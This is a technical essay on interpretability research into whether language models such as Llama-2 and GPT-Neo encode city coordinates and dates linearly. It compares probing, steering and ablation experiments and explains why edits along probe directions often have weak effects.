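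They also removed every count of two months appearing together, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words still provide information about the order. For example, "ski" appears more often with December than with August. They argue that geography should be similarly robust, though they ran this test only on months. If they are right, a model would still learn cities' positions even if no two city names appeared together in its training text.

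Even if a coordinate comes entirely from word counts, later layers can use it. Karkada and colleagues themselves consider such geometry important because models use it in their computations. Steering can test whether a model uses a coordinate, but not whether the coordinate came from word counts or from something richer.

Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model has a mesh of reference points at several scales, such as continents, countries and cities, and represents each place as a mixture of the nearest ones. This idea falls between labels and waves. Moving a city would then mean gradually replacing some reference points in its mixture with others. A single straight direction would do this badly, for the same reason as in the example with three countries.

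### Edits that would separate the accounts

The best test would change a city's encoded coordinates to those of a distant place. Tokyo and Tehran both lie at about 35.7° N, but Tokyo is at 139.7° E and Tehran at 51.4° E, so moving Tokyo to Tehran lowers the longitude by about 88 degrees and leaves the latitude unchanged. If later layers use the encoded position, the edit should raise "Iran" more than any other answer when the prompt asks for the country.

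If the model has only a list of countries, the edit changes each country's feature in proportion to its weight in the probe, which follows the country's longitude relative to the average. Iran lies east of the average, so its feature should fall, while those of Mexico and the United States should rise. The two accounts therefore predict opposite changes in the score for Iran, and an experimenter could see which one occurs even if the answer remained "Japan". Buenos Aires, the target Chen and colleagues used, is less informative because it lies in the far south-west of the map, where both accounts predict a gain for Argentina.

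The same design works within a country, using a probe trained after country information is removed. If the model uses a position, moving Houston north in small steps should make "Oklahoma" more likely and then "Kansas". If it uses only a list of states, the northernmost ones, such as Washington and Minnesota, should become more likely than the others from the first step. Both experiments need random edits of equal length for comparison, and a curved version of the edit in case the position lies on a curve.

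The predictions are reversed for ablation. If the country account is right, removing the latitude and longitude directions should change few answers, because in the imagined model with 200 countries, removing the latitude direction takes only about 2% of the Norwegian feature out of a Norwegian city's representation. Removing the 200 or so country directions should ruin answers about currency, language and location. If the model uses coordinates, removing only the latitude and longitude directions should damage answers about distances and nearest neighbours, and removing the country directions should leave some knowledge of where a town lies within its country.

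The questions need care, because a model with a good internal map may still name a famous city's country from memory. Questions about the nearest foreign capital, or a large town within a day's drive, are harder to answer from a memorized label alone.

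## Why similar edits have large, small or no effects

Most edits to places and dates change a model's activations in its middle layers, usually at a name, but their effects differ widely. One edit shifted the birth year a model gave for Karl Popper by 110 years, while another did not stop a model from placing Tokyo in Japan. The table lists the main experiments.

| Experiment | Model | Edit | Question | Effect | Control |
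|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and Tegmark | Llama-2-7B | Pin one time neuron in layer 19, on all tokens | Decade of a song, film or book | Can change the decade for all three works | Nine other neurons |
| Gurnee and Tegmark | Llama-2-7B | Set one of four neurons to zero | Next word in Wikipedia text | Loss rises by at most 2.25 in any context | None |
| *More than Correlation* | GPT-Neo | Move the city towards its true coordinates, layer 12 | Country | Accuracy +0.0018 | None |
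| *More than Correlation* | GPT-Neo | Move the city away from its true coordinates, layer 12 | Country | Accuracy −0.4959 | None |
| *More than Correlation* | GPT-Neo | Move Tokyo towards Buenos Aires | Country, from a trained classifier | Scores shift, answer stays Japan | None for this edit |
| Heinzerling and Inui | Llama 2 13B | Add a learned direction around the name, five layers | Birth year, latitude, longitude | Rank correlations 0.84, 0.76, 0.55 | Directions for other properties |
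| El-Shangiti and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Add a learned direction at the second of two names | Who is older, which place is further north | Clear for years, weak for latitude | Random vector |
| Modell | Llama-2-7B | Steer along a curve at the title | Release year | Often within two years of the target | Unedited model |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Swap in part of another city's activation, layer 16 | Latitude, longitude | New value in 47.6% and 46.0% of swaps | Questions about other attributes |
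| *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* | Llama-3.2-3B | Add a direction at the final token | Position of an object described in the prompt | Intended word in 74.3% of cases | None |

Effects tend to be larger when the question asks for the edited quantity. GPT-Neo had to name a country after an edit to coordinates, so it needed a further step between the edit and the answer. This doesn't explain every result, because latitude swaps failed more than half the time even though the question asked for the latitude.

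The effect column also mixes measures that can give different results for the same edit. Suppose a model's logit for "Japan" is 10 higher than its logit for "Argentina", and an edit cuts that lead to 5. The odds of "Argentina" against "Japan" rise by a factor of about 148, but the answer doesn't change, so a count of changed answers shows no effect. A rank correlation can instead make a small effect look large, since it can be perfect even when the answers barely move.

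Some edits could have weak effects because the representation is curved or because the model stores only a list of countries. But an edit can fail even if the model stores latitude along a straight line and uses that information.

### The probe and the later layers may read different directions

A small example shows how. Suppose an activation has only two entries:

x₁ = z + u
x₂ = u

Here z is a city's latitude, and u is an unrelated quantity, such as the city's fame. A probe with weights w = (1, −1) computes x₁ − x₂ and recovers z exactly, so its R² is 1.

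The smallest edit that raises the probe's reading by 1 is w/|w|², or (0.5, −0.5). Its effect on the rest of the model depends on which combination of the entries a downstream reader uses. The next table shows this edit and a second one, (1, 0), for three possible readers.

| Reader's weights | What it reads | Change after adding (0.5, −0.5) | Change after adding (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | z | 1 | 1 |
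| (1, 0) | z + u | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | z + 2u | 0 | 1 |

The smallest edit changes the city's fame as well as its latitude. Since x₂ contains only u, lowering x₂ by 0.5 lowers fame by 0.5. The latitude then has to rise by 1 for x₁ to rise by 0.5. For the reader with weights (1, 1), the gain of 1 from latitude and the loss of 2 × 0.5 from fame cancel out.

Adding (1, 0) raises the latitude without changing the fame, so all three readers respond fully. This edit has a length of 1, compared with 0.71 for the other. An experimenter who picks the shortest edit that changes the probe's output will therefore pick the other edit, which the readers may not respond to.

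Haufe and colleagues (2014) described this problem for brain imaging in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They distinguish a linear model's weights from a signal's pattern. The weights extract the signal from the measurements, and the pattern is how the measurements change when the signal changes. A measurement can have a large weight even if it contains none of the signal. In the example, x₂ has a weight of −1 but contains no information about latitude, and the probe uses it only to cancel u.

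For a single property, the pattern can be calculated from the probe's readings ŷ:

a = Cov(x, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

If z and u are independent, this gives (1, 0), the edit that every reader registers.

In practice, latitude is correlated with climate, language and many other things. If latitude (z) and fame (u) both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the pattern becomes (1.5, 0.5). Adding it raises latitude by 1 and fame by 0.5. An edit along the pattern is therefore more likely to have an effect, but the effect is harder to attribute to latitude alone.

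El-Shangiti and colleagues used the first partial least squares direction, which is a pattern because it points along the covariance between the activations and the answers. The edits to GPT-Neo instead followed the gradient of a probe, which runs along the probe's weights if the probe is linear. This may be one reason why moving cities towards their true coordinates had so little effect.

Probe weights and activation patterns differ in real models. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, trained probes to distinguish three kinds of mistake that Llama-3.1-8B makes on medical questions. The probe weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.23 to 0.54 with the differences between average activations, yet the two classified the mistakes about equally well (51.2% and 51.5% correct, compared with 33.3% for guessing). In the taxi-route model, edits along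 probe directions worked less well than edits that used the model's own features.

The probe direction probably overlaps at least partly with directions that Llama-2 uses, since an edit along it would change the input to any neurons that Gurnee and Tegmark found with input weights close to that direction. But a few such neurons may have little influence on the model's answer.

### Removing the probe direction can leave the latitude in place

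In the same example, ablating the component along w = (1, −1) turns the activation (z + u, u) into (z/2 + u, z/2 + u). The probe then outputs 0 for every city. The next table shows the outputs of the other readers and the result of subtracting z along the pattern (1, 0).

| Reader's weights | Before | After removing the probe direction | After subtracting z along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | z | 0 | 0 |
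| (1, 0) | z + u | z/2 + u | u |
| (1, 1) | z + 2u | z + 2u | 2u |

A model that relied on the reader with weights (1, 1) would answer exactly as before. The experimenter might conclude that the model does not use latitude, although the reader's input still depends on latitude. A new probe trained on the ablated activations would reveal the problem, reaching an R² of 0.2 if z and u are independent and have equal variance.

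Subtracting z along the pattern removes the latitude for all three readers and leaves u untouched. In general the edit is

h′ = h − (w·(h − μ))·a

where μ is the average activation and a is scaled so that w·a = 1. The probe weights measure how much latitude to remove, and the pattern determines where to remove it. LEACE, a published method for erasing a concept from activations, follows the same principle. Simply deleting the direction (1, 0) would be a mistake, because it sets x₁ to zero and so destroys information about fame as well.

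Liu also reports a large ablation effect that came from fitting the directions to quirks of the examples used to test them. Removing three directions from the 4,096-dimensional activations cut a classifier's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8%. But when he found the directions on one half of the data and tested them on the other, accuracy barely changed (−0.2 percentage points). A latitude direction should therefore be found with one set of cities and tested with questions about another.

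### An edit at the name can come too late

To state a city's latitude, a model has to use attention heads to move that information from the city's name to the end of the question, where it predicts the answer. Once the information has moved, changing the activation at the name has little effect on the answer.

In the models tested so far, this seems to happen around the middle layers, where the edits by Modell and by El-Shangiti and colleagues lost their effect.

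Probe scores stay high in later layers, so experimenters tend to choose those layers. Gurnee and Tegmark's main scores, for example, come from around layer 19 in Llama-2-7B. At that layer, the name's last token still holds the coordinates, but the rest of the model may no longer read them from that token. An edit along the right direction could then fail only because it was made too late.

This also helps explain why pinning the time neuron L19.3610 changed the predicted decade, even though the neuron is in layer 19, where Modell's edits at the title had almost no effect. Gurnee and Tegmark pinned it on every token, so the effect probably came from the tokens after the title.

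Huang and colleagues swapped cities at layer 16, close to where Modell's edits began to fail in the same model. Editing this late may explain some of the failed swaps of latitude and longitude. But the same method at the same layer changed the continent and the country in about two-thirds of swaps, so timing could explain all the failures only if the model carries coordinates forward earlier than it does continent and country.

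Editing much earlier can fail too, because the model may not have computed the fact yet. In RAVEL, subspaces from before layer 8 did not work on new cities. The useful range of layers for editing a city's coordinates in Llama-2-7B may therefore be as narrow as 8 to 16.

Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, measured how the success of repairing a corrupted activation depends on the layer. They gave three models text descriptions of engineering sketches and added noise to the tokens for one shape. They then restored the clean activation at one layer and checked whether a probe's prediction about that shape recovered. It almost always did when they restored the activation in the first one or two layers. The recovery rate was between 0.748 and 0.844 at layer 4, and between 0.441 and 0.576 at the layer where the probe reads.

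By then the damage had probably spread to other tokens. The noise on one shape had also changed the prediction for an unrelated pair of shapes in about 35% of cases. Liang and colleagues warn against concluding that the information exists only in early layers, since an early repair also leaves more layers to use the restored information. These rates are based on a probe's predictions, so they do not show how the models' own answers would change.

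The layer where an edit works best can suggest what the edit does. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, vectors for concepts such as Paris worked best about 80% of the way through the model, far later than edits to birth years or release dates. The test used neutral prompts such as "My favourite … is" and measured whether words linked to the concept became more likely. A late edit can promote such words directly, whereas an edit that works only at the name and only before the middle layers is more likely to have changed what the model recalls about that name.

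### Other components can make up for what is missing

A model may also restore some of what an ablation removes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) ablated attention layers while a model recalled facts, and found that another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which encourages backups by randomly switching off parts of a network during training. Each ablation affected only a few later layers.

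*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much other components compensate when a single attention head is ablated, an effect called self-repair, in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of text. The study compared the head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with how much that logit fell after the ablation. If a head contributes 2 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5, the other components have made up the remaining 1.5. Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers, but it was imperfect.

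Part of this compensation can occur without backup. Llama models rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, so removing one component makes the others relatively larger. If those components also raise the correct answer's logit, that logit will fall less than expected.

Both studies removed attention heads or layers, and it is a conjecture that the same happens when a latitude direction is removed. A later layer might rebuild the latitude from the city's country and climate, or attention might copy it again from an earlier token of the name. An experimenter could check this by probing the layers after the ablation. If latitude becomes readable again, ablating the direction at each later layer as well would keep it out.

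Heinzerling and Inui spread their edits over five layers for this reason, but edits at several layers can add up to a total that is far too large, as Yudin's weekday edits probably did. Dividing the intended total among the layers would reduce that risk.

Self-repair can explain why zeroing a single neuron in Llama-2 had modest effects. It is a poor explanation for an ablation with no effect, because the measured repair was incomplete. It also does little to explain the GPT-Neo results, where the experimenters added information instead of removing it. But *The Hydra Effect* reports that late layers tend to lower the score of the model's most likely token, which could weaken a steering effect after the answer has begun to change.

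### Too small to matter or large enough to break the model

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* tests edit strengths from 0.25 to 8 times the activation's length. In the Qwen3 models, the steering effect rose with strength, peaked at a low to intermediate strength that differed for each model, and then fell as stronger edits damaged the output.

An experiment that tests one edit strength measures only one point on the curve relating strength to effect. An edit can fail to produce the intended answer because it changes the model's activations too little or too much. Edit strengths are hard to compare across the experiments on places and dates because they are expressed in different units: 80 gradient steps for GPT-Neo, the range of natural values for the learned number directions, and a fixed multiplier of 100 for release years.

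GPT-Neo's large drop in accuracy may have come from an oversized edit. The Tokyo edit may have been too small, since it moved the scores in the expected direction without changing the answer. Testing a series of edit strengths would show whether GPT-Neo ever outputs "Argentina" before its output breaks down.

Single neurons may be especially hard to steer with. The same audit found that holding the activation of the neuron most selective for a concept at a fixed value damaged the output instead of producing the concept, while a direction spread over many neurons did produce it. The neurons had also looked about three times as selective on the examples used to choose them as on new ones.

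Even at a well-chosen strength, the same vector can work for one input and fail for another. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, attribute this to overlap between concept directions, which is unavoidable when a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. The change needed to make a particular input express a concept is a sum of many overlapping directions. A steering vector averages many examples, so it differs somewhat from the ideal change for any one of them.

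Gao and colleagues argue that an experimenter can estimate the size of this departure but not whether it will help or hinder, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same change. Their experiments on 100 concepts in several models were consistent with this account. If the account holds for places, the same latitude vector could change the answer for Tokyo but not for Lima. The averages in most of the experiments above would not show this, so results for individual cities would be useful.

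### Steering the position of an object in the prompt

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* reports a success rate of 74.3%, which is high compared with the results for latitude. The researchers gave short descriptions, such as "The cup is above the table," to a version of Llama-3.2-3B trained to follow instructions, and asked where the object was. They added a direction for one of six spatial relations at the final token before the model's reply. A trial succeeded if the reply contained the intended word.

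The average conceals large differences between the relations, each tested 100 times:

- **Above, below and left:** 100% success
- **Right:** 79%
- **In front:** 62%
- **Behind:** 5%

The way the researchers built the steering vectors may best explain why "behind" did far worse than "in front of". In the full activations at layer 24, the vectors for "in front" and "behind" are nearly at right angles (83.5°), but after reduction to three dimensions they come within 6° of being exact opposites. The steering directions came from the reduced space, so the one for "behind" was almost the reverse of "in front" and may have little to do with how the model represents "behind". The paper suggests that "in front of" is harder to steer because it has several tokens, but this doesn't explain the worse result for "behind", which is a single word.

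An edit can succeed more easily in this experiment than in those on cities. The edited relation is itself the answer to the question, the edit is at the token where the model starts to answer, and success is judged on a single word. The model doesn't have to recall a fact, carry it over from a name or combine it with anything else.

The edit may only make a word more likely. A direction that separates prompts about "above" from prompts about "below" probably also promotes the words themselves, so adding it just before the reply could produce "above" without changing the represented position of the cup. The paper presents its result as evidence that the model uses the spatial representation when it generates text, but the test can't rule out that the edit only promoted the word. The test also didn't include a random direction for comparison.

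A reversed question would distinguish an edit that changes an object's represented position from one that only promotes a word. Suppose the prompt puts the cup below the table and the edit is meant to move it above. When asked where the table is relative to the cup, the model should answer "below" if the edit changed the cup's position, but "above" if it only promoted that word. Another option is to ask which object is higher, because there is no obvious reason for the edit to promote the word "cup". The test would also be more informative if the edit were applied at the tokens for the cup, before the question.

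The same approach could work for questions about real places. After an edit that moves Tokyo south of the equator, the model's answer should be "south" when asked whether Tokyo is north or south of Singapore, and "north" when asked the same about Singapore relative to Tokyo. An edit that only makes the word "south" more likely would produce the wrong answer to the second question.

### Information that a probe can read and steering cannot control

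Two audits from 2026 report cases in which a probe finds information but steering has little or no useful effect. Neither is about geography.

Liang and colleagues tested whether language models represent relations between pairs of shapes, such as "parallel" or "tangent", in engineering sketches. They trained probes to choose among eight relations and scored them by macro-F1, which averages performance over the classes. Chance is 0.125 and a perfect score is 1. The probes scored 0.678 to 0.720 on eight pretrained models and 0.475 to 0.546 on the same networks with random weights. But when the models had to choose the relation themselves, they scored only 0.028 to 0.344.

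The researchers then steered three of the models from "no constraint" towards "parallel". They used the difference between the average activations of the two classes, scaled to a length of up to 8, and compared it with ten random directions of equal length. At the greatest strength, 0 to 7.0% of answers changed to "parallel", compared with 0.5 to 8.2% for the random directions. On a second task, about whether a whole sketch was fully constrained, steering never produced the target answer at any strength.

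The mismatch between weights and patterns can't easily explain this result, because the steering vector was a difference of averages, which is the pattern for two classes. The vector's size or the choice of layer could still explain it. A vector of length 8 may be large in one model and small in another, since activation lengths differ between models. The two layers tested were layer 4, which may be too early, and the layer where the probe scored best, which may be too late (layer 26 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B).

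A simpler explanation is that these models weren't using the relation to choose an answer, so changing it would not affect their choice. Without steering, the three models scored 0.089, 0.141 and 0.129 on the task, about the same as chance.

Brief fine-tuning on 400 labelled pairs created or strengthened such a connection, and the same three models then scored 0.637 to 0.699. Liang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can also change the representation, so the improvement does not prove that the models already had everything they needed.

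Liu studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe could tell these failures from other mistakes 71.6% of the time, which is a weak signal because always choosing the more common class would score 66.7%. Liu tried 29 ways of steering the model away from mistakes, using probe directions, differences between averages and combinations of layers. On 1,273 questions, none of them produced a meaningful gain in accuracy. The steering method itself worked, since it had a significant effect when applied to the model's tendency to refuse requests.

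When Liu erased the direction linked to these failures, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points, while ten random erasures raised it by 0.3 points on average. About 85–88% of the direction overlapped with directions involved in answering correctly, and steering with the shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. The model evidently depended on something in the direction, but steering along it did not correct the model's mistakes.

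Srivastav found the reverse for language, where adding a direction switched the output from English to Chinese but removing it at the same layers did little. A model can use either language in any sentence, but a correct medical answer depends on the particular question, so no single vector can supply it.

As with the medical answer, the right country or latitude depends on the input, in this case the city. Questions about places can also resemble the engineering task, when the model can state a fact but does not use it. Llama 3 8B, for example, could state latitudes but did little better than chance at comparing them. Testing the unedited model on the task first would help show whether a weak result comes from the direction or from the model's inability to do the task.
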